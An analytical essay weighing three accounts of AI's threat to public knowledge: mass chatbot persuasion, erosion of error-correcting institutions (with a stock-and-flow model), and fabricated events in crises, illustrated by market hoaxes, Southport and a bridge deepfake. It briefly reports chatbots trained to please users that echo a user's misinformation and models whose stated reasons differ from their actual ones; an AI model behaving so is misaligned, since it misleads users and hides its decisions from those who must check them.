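Opponents can also make an AI less persuasive by calling it biased. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans discuss with ChatGPT an economic misconception that they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party, and saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with one of that party's leading politicians. This cut persuasion by 28%. The share of people who completely reversed their opinion fell from 34% to 22%, and those who had seen the message wrote more and argued back more. But ChatGPT was defending the consensus among economists, so the message helped people keep their false beliefs. A party could use the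 same method to keep its supporters believing something false.

A more neutral warning had a larger effect. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans, some of whom were told that a language model can be "prompted" to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning roughly halved the change in their opinions without significantly reducing their trust in AI generally. The topics were political disputes with decent arguments on both sides, so the result does not show whether warned readers resist false claims more than true ones. A hostile campaign also will not show readers the warning, so someone else has to.

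Rival campaigns may also cancel each other out. If both parties in an election send equally persuasive chatbots to the same voters, the net shift could be close to zero, however large each effect is. This protection fails if one side has much better access to AI, or if the company behind the chatbots decides which positions they will argue for.

### Supply, demand and attention

In 2023 Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. They pointed out that false stories were already plentiful and easy to produce, yet most people saw few of them. The small minority who consumed a lot wanted such material and knew where to find it. If demand and attention limit how much misinformation people consume, producing ten times as much would change little.

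Evidence from actual use supports this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that getting content in front of people often costs more than generating it. AI companies that investigated influence operations on their own systems found little sign that people had shared the output widely. Only about 1% of the content that social media users or platforms flag as misleading is identified as AI-generated. However, that figure depends on somebody recognising AI text, which is hard, and it covers posts rather than private conversations.

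Ullrich Ecker and colleagues argued in a 2024 comment in *Nature* that sceptics underrate the threat that misinformation poses to democracy. I think the strongest point on their side is that a false belief can be dangerous even if only a minority holds it. The false claim that Donald Trump had won the 2020 election never persuaded most Americans, but it persuaded enough of them for a crowd to storm the Capitol. Demand for misinformation can also grow. Politicians and broadcasters repeated that claim for months, and people who had not been looking for a story about fraud came to want one.

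Both sides were arguing mainly about posts and articles, which people can scroll past. Chatbot users, by contrast, ask a question and read the reply. The people who asked about sore eyes and were told about bixonimania were not looking for medical misinformation. So the demand argument is persuasive about AI-written propaganda, but much less so about errors or slants in the replies of a chatbot that people consult anyway.

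### Reach times effect

A rough estimate of the effect on a whole population needs three numbers: the shift in each person reached, the share of that shift that lasts, and the share of the population reached. As an illustration, suppose that a campaign moves each listener by 4 points, that 40% of the shift lasts, and that 5% of people have the conversation:

4 × 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.08 points

The shift is about the same size as the one among Harris supporters, and the lasting share is close to the British result after a month, but the 5% is an assumption. The table shows the results of changing one or two of the numbers at a time.

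| Case | Shift in each listener | Share that lasts | Share of people reached | Change in the population average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 4 points | 40% | 5% | 0.08 points |
| No fading at all | 4 points | 100% | 5% | 0.20 points |
| Estimated maximum from the 2025 British trials | 15.9 points | 40% | 5% | 0.32 points |
| Half the population reached | 4 points | 40% | 50% | 0.80 points |
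| Maximum shift and half the population | 15.9 points | 40% | 50% | 3.2 points |

Reach has by far the most room to grow. Preventing all fading would multiply the result by 2.5, matching the strongest persuasion in the British trials would multiply it by four, and reaching everybody instead of 5% of people would multiply it by 20. Tappin (2025) argues more generally, in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, whereas the best messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. So for the danger to be large, persuasion would have to reach more than 5% of people.

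Everyday chatbot use could extend the reach of AI persuasion. By early 2026 at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, according to Bengio and colleagues, and no campaign had to pay them to. Most of their questions aren't about politics, but a chatbot can bring it up. Jacob Teeny, a psychologist at Northwestern University, gives Science News the example of a user who asks about dinner and learns that the dish is Kamala Harris's favourite. A remark like that would presumably move people far less than a nine-minute argument, so wider reach may come with a smaller shift in each person's views.

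Repetition could also raise the share that lasts. If a person had one such conversation a month, each added 4 points, and 40% of the accumulated shift survived until the next, the shift would settle at about 2.7 points just before each conversation and 6.7 just after. A single conversation would leave 1.6 points after a month. If the conversations reached half the population, the average shift across the whole population would range from 1.3 to 3.3 points. This assumes that the tenth conversation works as well as the first, which is doubtful, because people get bored and their views can only move so far. Researchers may not find out soon, because Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, estimate that an experiment able to detect the build-up from repeated doses of partisan media would need an unrealistic number of participants.

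Rival campaigns would also cancel each other out less. If half the population is reached, and 60% of the conversations favour one side and 40% the other, the net change is 0.16 points, compared with 0.80 if they all favour the same side. But if nearly everyone uses two or three chatbots that lean the same way on some question, no opposing campaign offsets the lean, and users share the same errors, which is also what makes a group of copiers so unreliable. The lean could arise unintentionally from training data, or from a developer's choice about what the model will and won't argue.

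The average change in opinion is also a poor guide to the risk of violence, though a reasonable one for elections, because it can hide large changes in a few people. A mean shift of 4 points on a 100-point scale could come from everybody moving a little, or from one person in 25 moving from one end of the scale to the other. In Hackenburg and colleagues' contest between AI and human persuaders, 48% of those who opposed a policy at the start supported it after talking with the AI. If 5% of a country's 50 million adults listened to an AI, and one in 100,000 of those 2.5 million listeners came to think that violence was justified, that would be 25 people, too few to noticeably change the average.

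### The same tool for correcting beliefs

The abilities that make chatbots good at spreading beliefs also make them good at removing them. In a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and Rand, 2,190 people discussed a conspiracy theory with GPT-4, which was instructed to talk them out of it. Although the beliefs were important to the people who held them, Bengio and colleagues report that belief fell by 16.5 points after three exchanges and that an effect remained two months later. This counts against the claim that nothing can help people who reject official sources, since conspiracy believers are the obvious example of such people. They may refuse to listen to a government agency but still listen to a chatbot that answers their particular objections.

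Warnings in advance can work too. Just before the 2024 American election, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues gave registered voters AI-written material that rebutted rumours about voting by non-citizens or about dead people on the electoral rolls (*AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, 2026). Some read an article and most talked with a chatbot, while a control group got material on a neutral subject. All 5,432 participants then read real articles that made the false claims. On a scale from 0 to 10, belief in the rumours was 0.32 points lower among those who had received the rebuttal, and still 0.20 points lower about a week later. Belief in other election rumours, which the material had not mentioned, fell by roughly half a point. Short articles worked about as well as chatbots and took less of the reader's time.

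The effects are small, and corrections face the same limit on reach as propaganda, since a committed believer is unlikely to seek out a debunking chatbot. Chatbots can also persuade people to adopt conspiracy theories, as Hackenburg and colleagues note. Whether they move people toward the truth depends on the instructions that developers and users give them and on the material they can draw on. In one of the conspiracy conversations, a participant doubted that burning jet fuel could have brought down the World Trade Center, because it isn't hot enough to melt steel. GPT-4 replied that steel doesn't have to melt, and cited the American Institute of Steel Construction for the fact that it loses about half its strength at 650 degrees Celsius. The model could give that answer because engineers had tested steel and published the results.

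## The view that losing the means of correction is the main danger

On the correction view, the main danger is that AI will weaken work whose results other people can check and dispute, such as the engineers' tests of steel. Its supporters accept that AI may spread many falsehoods, but they point out that people have always believed plenty of them. European doctors bled their patients for some two thousand years. The practice declined after Pierre Louis, a physician in Paris, compared pneumonia patients in the 1830s and found that bleeding did them little good, and after other doctors read his figures and argued about them. Without people like Louis and readers who take them seriously, a society keeps its old errors and adds new ones.

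### The argument from recovery

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that human judgement deserves trust only because people can correct their mistakes through discussion and experience. In his view, experience alone is not enough, because people also have to discuss what it means, and facts change minds only when someone presents them. Mill concluded that we can rely on our judgement only while we keep the means of correcting it at hand.

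Karl Popper, a twentieth-century philosopher of science, added that correction takes more than one person. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* he imagined Robinson Crusoe building a laboratory on his island and writing papers whose results match those of our own science. Popper argued that Crusoe would still not be doing science, because nobody else could check his work. He thought that scientists are as biased as anyone, and that science is objective only because they criticise one another in public.

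Modern societies have too many claims for everyone to check together. The American journalist Jonathan Rauch (2018), in *The Constitution of Knowledge*, asks whether the government should send Elvis Presley a Social Security cheque, since some Americans believe he is alive. Somebody has to settle such questions for public purposes, and somebody has to decide who. In a later book with the same title, Rauch gives the job to a network of institutions. Merion West quotes his comparison of them to filtering and pumping stations, each of which looks for errors and passes on whatever survives. According to the Washington Examiner's *How to seek truth*, Rauch grants that universities and newspapers make terrible mistakes, but values them because they let people correct mistakes "on an industrial scale".

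In his 2024 book *Nexus*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari asks which institutions can correct themselves. He uses "self-correcting mechanism" to mean a procedure by which an institution finds and admits its own errors. Harari compares the American constitution with the Ten Commandments. Both originally accepted slavery, but only the constitution included a procedure for amending it, which Americans used to abolish slavery in 1865. Harari also denies that easy communication is enough to correct errors. One of the bestsellers of early printing was a manual for hunting witches, and tens of thousands of people died in witch hunts before courts and scholars stopped believing such books.

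If these writers are right, a false belief does limited damage as long as somebody can expose it, while the loss of correction makes all errors last longer, including future ones, though probably not forever. Mill thought that persecutors could suppress a truth for centuries but that later generations would usually rediscover it. Still, exposing a bad treatment doesn't help the people who have already died of it.

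### A model of uncorrected errors

A simple model shows how the loss of correction differs from a rise in falsehoods. Let *S* be the stock of uncorrected errors in circulation. Each year *i* new errors appear, and society corrects a fraction *c* of the stock:

yearly change in *S* = *i* − *cS*

The stock stops changing when *cS* equals *i*, so it settles at *i*/*c*. With 60 new errors a year and a correction rate of 0.4, it settles at 150. Doubling the inflow to 120 raises the stock to 300, and so does halving the correction rate to 0.2.

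Halving the correction rate slows recovery from a shock, while doubling the inflow of errors does not. Suppose a war adds 100 extra errors all at once. At a correction rate of 0.4, half of them are gone after 1.7 years, whatever the inflow. At a rate of 0.2, that takes 3.5 years. Halving the correction rate also increases the stock of errors more slowly at first, by 30 a year compared with 60 when the inflow doubles, so people have more time to respond but less reason to notice.

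So far the correction rate does not depend on how many errors there are. In practice it might fall as they pile up, because checkers rely on earlier findings, some of which are now false, and because they get tired. Singh (2025), in *Epistemic Destabilization*, calls the tiredness "validation fatigue" and suggests ways to measure it, though without any data so far. To include this effect, replace *cS* with

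*c*₀ × *S* × (1 − *S*/*M*)

Here *c*₀ is the correction rate when there are hardly any errors, and *M* is the stock of errors at which correction stops. If *c*₀ is 0.4 and *M* is 1,000, society corrects the most errors, 100 a year, when the stock is 500. With a smaller stock there are fewer errors to correct, and with a larger one the checkers are too overloaded to correct as many.

| New errors a year | Stock settles at | Stock beyond which it cannot recover | Time to remove half of a small disturbance |
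|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 82 | 918 | 2.1 years |
| 60 | 184 | 816 | 2.7 years |
| 90 | 342 | 658 | 5.5 years |
| 99 | 450 | 550 | 17 years |
| More than 100 | Never settles | None | Never |

At 60 new errors a year, the stock of uncorrected errors settles at 184. If new errors exceed 100 a year, the stock grows without limit. A temporary shock can have the same result. If one pushes the stock to 900 while the inflow stays at 60, society corrects only 36 errors a year, and the stock keeps growing. It would shrink only if the inflow fell below 36.

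The model is an illustration, since nobody has measured *M* or *c*₀ for a real society, and one error about a vaccine can matter more than a hundred about celebrities. Its main assumption could also be wrong, because people sometimes check more as errors accumulate. The Canadian paediatric journal, for example, corrected its fictional cases in bulk after a magazine article. If scandals regularly have this effect, the correction rate rises with the stock of errors and there is no point of no return.

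### How AI could weaken correction

Two papers from 2026 collect the ways in which AI could do this. Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *AI Epistemic Risks*, name persuasion, cognitive offloading (handing mental work to a machine) and feedback loops, and expect them to strengthen one another. Among the 30 authors are Hackenburg and Rand, whose experiments supply much of the evidence for the mass-persuasion view, so the two views are not rival camps. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a working draft from March 2026, describe seven ways in which AI could stop institutions from taking in information, processing it and reporting back:

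- Public debate narrows because many people use similar models.
- Personalised assistants harden their users' existing beliefs.
- Machine-written submissions clog government offices.
- Plausible content becomes much cheaper to produce than to check.
- Officials and companies make decisions that nobody can audit.
- Governments that buy AI import the developer's values with it.
- Power shifts from citizens to whoever controls the AI.

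They connect these to gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of people's influence over their own institutions.

Deliberate attacks show most clearly that false claims are easier to produce than to check. In January 2024, robocalls imitating President Biden's voice reached about 25,000 voters in New Hampshire and urged them not to vote in the primary. The calls cost almost nothing to make, but investigators in several states had to trace them. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that anyone correcting such a claim has to find its variants, establish where it came from, write a reply and get it through the same crowded channels in time to matter.

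A flood of AI-written text can do harm even if none of it is false. Suppose that 10,000 residents each use a chatbot to write a sincere, well-argued letter about a planning rule. Officials can no longer take a careful letter as a sign that its writer knows and cares about the subject. They still have to read the letters, which leaves less time for finding mistakes in the rule. In the model, the letters do not increase the inflow of errors, but they lower the correction rate. A more honest chatbot would not help, because the letters are already sincere.

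AI may also leave fewer people able to do the checking. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomised trials in which people who had used AI gave up sooner and did worse when they later worked without it. The timing of AI use seems to matter, however. Time (2026) describes research in which people with enough time did worse if they consulted AI early, partly because they remembered less and stuck to the model's framing. Those who thought the problem through before turning to AI engaged more deeply with opposing views. A newsroom or a court could therefore keep some of its skill by requiring staff to form a judgement before they see the AI's output.

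Hartzog and Silbey focus on how organisations pass on skill. An employee who takes over from another learns the job and adapts it to new circumstances, which stops if software takes over instead. They also cite a survey about "workslop", AI output that makes more work for whoever receives it. Of those who had received it from a colleague, 42% thought the colleague less trustworthy and 37% less intelligent. That could make it harder for colleagues to accept one another's corrections. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) goes further, warning that human review of AI-made knowledge could become obsolete. So far, the evidence on lost skill comes from individuals doing tasks. Whole professions may cope better because they can change how they train people.

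Feedback loops make errors harder to detect. A journal's citation of bixonimania, for example, made the fake disease more convincing to chatbots. Rivals can read and object to a false story in a newspaper, but they don't see the answers a chatbot gives one person in private. Developers also train chatbots to satisfy users, which rewards agreement. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which a model became significantly less accurate once the user showed a belief in misinformation. An assistant that remembers its user could keep agreeing with a false belief for months, and anyone who later tried to correct it would have to counter all those conversations.

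People may stop revising their own beliefs too. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) defines "belief offloading" as relying on an outside source to form, keep or revise a belief. In the paper's invented example, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot where to buy groceries, goes to the expensive Waitrose, and keeps going there. Months later a friend mentions that Aldi is cheaper and that most of their circle shops there. The correction depends on a friend who found out some other way, and if everyone in the city asked the same chatbot, there might be no friend who could offer it.

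A decision that nobody can examine is hard to correct. In an example from Hartzog and Silbey, an insurer's AI filter rejects a medical bill, and the patient learns only that her costs have gone up. She could appeal, but she doesn't know what to dispute. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues grant that human officials can be opaque too, but argue that AI is worse because its stated reasons may not be its actual ones, because a system can decide millions of cases where a caseworker decides hundreds, and because contracts and trade secrets can keep investigators out. Nobody yet has a way to question a model that is as reliable as cross-examining an official under oath.

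Hartzog and Silbey also worry about losing people who refuse to go along with a mistake. Their example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged an alarm about incoming American missiles to be false and did not pass it up the chain of command. He was right. A machine following the rules might have reported an attack, but so might an officer following them. Petrov corrected the error by disobeying his institution, so the example supports keeping people in such jobs but reflects badly on the institution.

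### Institutions that were failing before AI

In *The actual epistemic crisis*, the writer Cory Doctorow (2026) agrees that correction matters most but denies that AI is the root of the problem. He calls AI's assault on reality "an opportunistic infection", an illness that takes hold when the body's defences have already failed. He argues that each of us would need some 200 doctorates to judge whether our food, roofs, brakes and vaccines are safe, so we rely on expert agencies that hear evidence and make rules in public. Another post on his blog, Pluralistic, describes how those agencies are supposed to correct errors. People can challenge a rule in court if the agency broke its own procedures, and the agency can reopen a question when new evidence appears. Even people who cannot judge the chemistry behind a rule can see whether the regulators used to work for the companies they regulate.

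Doctorow argues that large companies captured these agencies long before chatbots existed. He supports vaccination and has had many Covid jabs, but not because he trusts the drug companies or the Food and Drug Administration, which he blames for letting the makers of OxyContin cause mass death. He also says leading newspapers helped a dishonest government start the Iraq war. He thinks deepfake frauds succeed partly because real institutions behave like fraudsters. Banks, for example, phone customers and demand personal details before explaining why they called.

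Hartzog and Silbey concede that institutions have been fragile and ineffective for some time, but they mostly describe how institutions ought to work. Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, objects in an abstract reprinted by Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?* that they never specify what they are comparing AI with. A chatbot's flawed legal advice compares poorly with a competent lawyer's, but many people cannot afford a lawyer and would otherwise get no advice.

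These are good objections to calling AI a death sentence for healthy institutions, but they don't show that AI is harmless. The law professor Paul Horwitz, who reviewed the exchange for Jotwell, compares AI to an accelerant on a house that is already burning. The same is true in the model. With *c*₀ at 0.4, the inflow has to rise by two-thirds, from 60 to more than 100 errors a year, before the stock of errors grows without limit. If regulatory capture had already cut *c*₀ to 0.25, society could correct at most 62.5 errors a year, and a 5% rise would be enough. If Doctorow's account is true, AI is therefore more dangerous, and restricting it would leave the original problem in place.

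### Institutions that protect errors

Another objection is that institutions often defend errors instead of removing them. In an example that Harari himself uses, the scientist Dan Shechtman saw a crystal pattern in 1982 that textbooks ruled out. The head of his research group asked him to leave, and Linus Pauling, who had won two Nobel Prizes, ridiculed him for years. Other laboratories found similar crystals. The International Union of Crystallography changed its definition of a crystal in 1992, and Shechtman won a Nobel Prize in 2011. Scientific institutions eventually corrected the error through their own procedures, although prestige delayed the correction.

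Checking can also introduce errors. Suppose that referees reject 80% of false claims and 5% of true ones. Of 1,000 claims, 100 of them false, they reject 80 false claims and 45 true ones. If only 50 are false, they reject 40 false claims and about 48 true ones. An institution that reviews mostly sound work can therefore do more harm than good, if rejecting a true claim is as bad as accepting a false one. The stock-and-flow model leaves this out because it treats every correction as correct.

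Defenders of the correction view should therefore care less about whether universities and newspapers survive than about whether these institutions track the truth, meaning that their conclusions would change if the facts or the evidence did. An agency that reaches the same verdict whatever the evidence is not a means of correction, so losing it would not make errors harder to correct. This condition makes the view easier to defend but harder to apply, since the agency's officials will insist that they do follow the evidence. It again raises Rauch's question of who should decide who gets to decide. His network helps because no member's decision is final. A court can overrule an agency, and a magazine can embarrass a journal, but the network would not correct an error that all its members share.

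### Cheaper checking

AI can also do some of the checking. A program can look up every reference in a manuscript and flag those that don't exist, and conversations with GPT-4 have persuaded some people to give up their conspiracy beliefs. Yang and colleagues think AI could improve people's reasoning to an unprecedented degree, though not by default. Marchal and colleagues expect well-calibrated systems to support human judgement and collective decisions.

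Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe how Taiwan responded in 2024 to fake social media advertisements that impersonated public figures. The government convened 447 randomly chosen citizens in 44 online rooms, and an AI system combined their proposals the same day. The citizens preferred to make platforms liable for such advertisements rather than have anyone judge content piece by piece. Parliament passed a law along those lines, and impersonation advertisements fell by 94% within a year. However, AI only helped to write the rule, and it was the law that reduced the advertisements. An advertisement that uses somebody's face without permission is also easier to rule on than a disputed claim about a drug.

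The gain from automated checking depends on whether an independent test exists. A cited paper can be looked up in a catalogue, and a computer can check a formal proof line by line, but many claims have no comparable test. *Who Checks the Fact Checkers* points out a circularity in automated misinformation detection. Builders need confirmed examples of misinformation to know that a detector works, but they need a reliable way of identifying misinformation to confirm those examples. If they take the examples from institutions that are making mistakes, the detector will repeat those mistakes faster and with more apparent authority.

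The systems that do the checking also need human oversight. An agency can use AI to sort a large volume of letters, but then a bias in the sorting determines whose letters an official reads. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues add that at some point a person has to understand and trust whatever system does the overseeing, so human attention is again in short supply. This limits how much AI can help with oversight but doesn't rule it out, because a person who audits a random sample of a machine's decisions can oversee far more decisions than one who makes every decision alone.

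If AI tripled both the inflow of errors and *c*₀, the model's stock of errors would stay at 184 and society would recover from shocks three times as fast. So the danger comes from AI speeding up production more than checking. That seems likely for a while, since anyone can start generating text with AI today, while a court has to change its procedures before it can use AI. Institutions adapted to the printing press and the internet, but Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reply that they may now have years instead of decades to adapt, and that AI could weaken the organisations that have to do so.

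### When beliefs decide which institutions survive

The most serious difficulty is that false beliefs and failing institutions may not be separate dangers. Voters choose the legislators who fund universities and health agencies. A court's judgment has little effect if enough people think they may ignore it. Hartzog and Silbey themselves hold that an institution lasts only while people inside and outside it believe in its purpose and competence. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues likewise treat citizens' ability to revise their beliefs and institutions' ability to respond as two parts of one capacity. A campaign to persuade people that all judges take bribes targets beliefs first, but if it succeeds, it also damages the courts.

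Proponents of the mass-persuasion view can therefore reply that if persuasion can destroy the means of correction, it would be futile to protect courts and journals while ignoring what people believe about them. This reply is stronger for some beliefs than for others. Believing that Elvis is alive doesn't threaten the process that could correct the error, but someone who thinks that every scientist is paid to lie will reject the correction and may vote to close the laboratory. Counting false beliefs gives both errors the same weight, even though only the belief about scientists makes other errors last longer.

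True beliefs can also lead people to distrust an institution. If Doctorow is right about the opioid scandal, people who distrust the Food and Drug Administration have noticed a real problem, and persuading them to trust it again would make their beliefs less accurate. In that case the agency has to earn back their trust by changing its behaviour, and better messages alone would be propaganda.

The second version of the model already allows for this loop. The term (1 − *S*/*M*) can stand for tired referees or, equally, for a public that supports its institutions less as its false beliefs accumulate. On that second reading, an inflow of more than 100 errors a year eventually disables the institutions, even if nobody attacks them directly.

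With the numbers used here, the stock would take decades to climb from 184 to 816, and until it passes 816, undoing the change is enough to bring it back down. The climb takes about 21 years if the inflow doubles from 60 to 120, and about 43 years if the inflow stays at 60 and *c*₀ falls by half. *AI Systematically Rewires the Flow of Ideas* (He, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) argues, without such a model, that early intervention may reverse AI's hidden influence on what people think. But in the early years the stock is still low and most corrections still work, so there would be little public pressure to intervene.

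## The view that one fabricated event in a crisis is the main danger

On the crisis view, AI could do its worst damage in an afternoon, whereas persuading a population takes months and an institution can decay for decades before it fails. A forged video or false report only has to convince a few decision-makers, or a nervous crowd, before somebody checks it. A general who launches missiles because of a forged video cannot recall them, even if everybody knows within a week that the video was fake.

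### When a short-lived fake can do harm

Such harm can happen when people act on a false report before it is corrected and nobody can undo the act. A newspaper that corrects a report within ten minutes is quick, but the correction comes too late for a trader who sold after two. Hilotin, in *When fake news meets oil markets*, observes that a made-up event only has to look credible until traders and their algorithms react, because they often have to decide before anyone confirms the news. A minister can delete a post and an investor can buy back a share, but nobody can undo an act that kills someone.

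### Markets and banks

In April 2013 hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, and posted that two explosions at the White House had injured the president. According to ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013), the post went out at 1:07 pm, and AP staff disclosed the breach within ten minutes. But nearly all American markets had fallen within three minutes, as Daily Maverick (2013) recounts, and the S&P 500 share index briefly lost $136.5 billion in value. Prices then recovered almost as fast, though anyone who had sold at the bottom still lost money. The story could be checked quickly, because it never appeared on AP's own news wire, as DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* points out.

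Ten years later, a picture of black smoke near the Pentagon had a smaller effect. Michigan Public (2023) reported that experts thought AI had probably generated it. One widely read account shared the picture at 10:06 am, and by 10:10 the stock market was down 0.26%, according to The Independent's *Fake AI image of Pentagon exploding goes viral on Twitter*. The local fire department denied the story, and prices bounced back. The AP hoax had no picture but moved the market about three times as far, presumably because traders trusted the account it came from.

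The largest price move followed a post by a cabinet minister, US Energy Secretary Chris Wright. On 10 March 2026, during the American and Israeli war with Iran, he falsely posted that the Navy had escorted an oil tanker through the Strait of Hormuz. *The fog of war is coming from inside the White House* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that American crude oil fell by as much as 19% and that one oil fund lost $84 million of its market value in ten minutes. Some of the fall may have had other causes, since President Trump had said the day before that the war was nearly over. Wright deleted the post within minutes and later blamed a miscommunication in his department, according to Bloomberg's *Wright Says He Takes ‘Full Ownership’ for Erroneous Tanker Post* (2026). Oil then recovered only part of its loss.

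A false rumour that a bank is failing is more dangerous than one about a share price because it can cause the bank to fail. Banks lend out most of what depositors give them, so even a sound bank cannot repay everyone at once. Euromoney's *WhatsApp pours fuel on Metro Bank’s PR fire* describes WhatsApp messages in May 2019 that told Metro Bank customers to empty their accounts and safe deposit boxes. The messages were believable because the bank had made a large accounting error that January, which had cut its market value by more than £1.5 billion (Withers, 2019, *Metro shares slip after British bank moves to reassure customers*). The bank survived, but customers queued at branches in west London over a weekend, and on the Monday its shares fell 11%, according to City AM's *Metro Bank shares sink to fresh all-time lows after Whatsapp rumours*.

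Customers can now withdraw money much faster than when they had to queue. On 9 March 2023, depositors took more than $40 billion, or 24% of deposits, out of Silicon Valley Bank in about eight hours, according to IEP Bocconi's *Crisis Preparedness in the Era of Digital Banking*. Silicon Valley Bank's losses were real, but a false rumour could spread just as quickly. Suppose a bank can pay out 15% of its deposits before it needs outside help. At Silicon Valley Bank's rate of 3% an hour, the bank would have five hours to correct a rumour. At 18% a month, the top of IEP Bocconi's range for the worst months of the 2008 crisis, it would have 25 days. AI could shorten the time further, because AI tools may soon be able to move customers' money automatically, according to Bloomberg's *Banks Must Prepare for a High-Speed Run on Deposits* (2026).

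### A riot, a bridge and a minister

The worst harm followed a real crime, a teenager's murder of three girls in Southport, north-west England, on 29 July 2024. Rumours spread that the killer was a Muslim migrant, and a parliamentary inquiry concluded that the lack of facts about him had allowed misinformation to grow. Stockwell (2026), in *Riot Starter*, traces the false information to Channel3Now, a news site with little human oversight, set up through a service for making money from AI-generated content. Other people used AI to make songs urging listeners to "hunt down" groups linked to the killer. Rioters attacked migrant communities and injured police officers.

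AI's contribution is hard to judge, since anyone could have typed the rumour. A faster correction might not have stopped the riots. On 1 August a judge allowed the press to name the suspect, who was born in Cardiff, but the rioting continued for several days. The correction had reached the public by then, but either it had not persuaded the rioters or it no longer mattered to them. Something similar may have happened in Belfast in June 2026, when false images of a stabbing victim circulated along with genuine footage of the attack. Crest Advisory describes the spread of the false images as "associated with disorder", which does not establish that they caused it.

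Network Rail, which runs Britain's tracks, responded sensibly to a fake picture of a railway bridge in Lancaster. The picture, which appeared to show serious damage, spread online after a small earthquake in December 2025. 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025) reports that Network Rail stopped trains for about an hour and a half, delaying 32 services. According to a minister's answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Railways* (2025), staff treat such a picture like a phone call from a stranger. They hold the trains while they inspect the site and check cameras and drivers' reports. If a collapse would do 10,000 times as much harm as a stoppage, stopping is right whenever the chance of real damage exceeds one in 10,000. But the same rule lets any prankster stop the trains, and after enough hoaxes staff might start to ignore true reports.

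In 2016 Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, had plenty of time to check a fake news story before responding to it, but he did not. Scroll.in's *Fake news story about Israel threatening Pakistan with nuclear attack irks Islamabad* dates the story to 20 December. It claimed that Israel's defence minister had threatened to destroy Pakistan with nuclear weapons if it sent troops to Syria, and it named the wrong man as minister. Three days later Asif tweeted that "Israel forgets Pakistan is a Nuclear state too". Israel's defence ministry denied the story the next day, and Asif deleted the tweet. Pakistani officials complained that he had consulted nobody, according to The Times of Israel's *Pakistani officials chide defense minister for Israel nuclear threat*. The relevant time is therefore how long people actually wait before responding, which may be far shorter than the time they have.

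| False claim | When people acted | When a correction came | AI's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosions at the White House, 2013 | Within 3 minutes | Within 10 minutes | None known |
| Israeli nuclear threat, 2016 | After 3 days | After 4 days | None known |
| Imminent failure of Metro Bank, 2019 | Within days | Within days | None known |
| Explosion at the Pentagon, 2023 | Within 4 minutes of a widely read post | The same morning | Probably made the picture |
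| Identity of the Southport suspect, 2024 | The next day | After 3 days, when the press named him | Made songs and images, and probably text for a site that spread the rumour |
| Damaged bridge in Lancaster, 2025 | Before any inspection | About 90 minutes after trains stopped | Probably made the picture |
| Navy escort through Hormuz, 2026 | Within minutes | Within minutes | None known |

In all seven cases, some people acted before the correction, but they did serious, irreversible harm only in Southport. Three of the cases involved AI-generated fakes, but the two cases with the largest market moves did not.

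AI fakes are becoming a normal part of crises. *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* (Horton, 2026) reports that researchers at the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security counted at least 15 major crises between July 2024 and early 2026 in which AI-made or AI-spread falsehoods played a role. After the terrorist attack at Bondi Beach in Australia, a deepfake that appeared to show a survivor staging his injuries got more than 10 million views. During the 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan, the chatbot Grok misidentified old footage of an airport in Sudan as an Indian missile strike on a Pakistani airbase. Both falsehoods added to the confusion of a crisis that had already begun, which is much less than starting one.

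### The Demos and CETaS exercise

No fake has yet brought down a banking system, so researchers have used hypothetical scenarios to study how one might. In September 2025, Demos and CETaS brought together 30 experts from industry, academia and government to work through four invented crises, and they published the results in January 2026. The crises were a financial crash; revenge violence after deepfakes blame a minority for a far-right chemical attack; a breakdown of the legal system after AI corrupts digital records; and a foreign power using its control of Britain's digital infrastructure to cripple essential services.

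Seger describes the crash as a chain of events:

1. Hostile states spend a long time weakening confidence in British banks with exaggerated but plausible stories.
2. Investigators discover small but real thefts from bank accounts. Propagandists present them as proof of a cover-up, and people stop believing official reassurances.
3. Panic spreads through social media and messaging apps, helped by deepfakes of trusted financial figures.
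4. So many customers try to move their money that banking apps slow down and fail.
5. One bank needs emergency support from the Treasury, which people take as confirmation that the system is collapsing.

The deepfakes appear only in the third step, and they work because the first two steps have already destroyed trust in the banks and the government. Most of the damage comes before the fabricated event, so the scenario supports the crisis view less than it first appears to.

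Seger argues that each step has a precedent. Examples include the Metro Bank rumour and a deepfake of Martin Lewis, a well-known British money adviser, which led one person to put £76,000 into a nonexistent fund. But precedents for the steps do not show how likely the whole chain is. If each of the five steps had a 50% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain would happen about 3% of the time. At 80% a step, it would happen about 33% of the time. Nobody knows the real probabilities. The organisers also used red-teaming, in which participants deliberately look for ways to make a system fail, so they were likely to find some.

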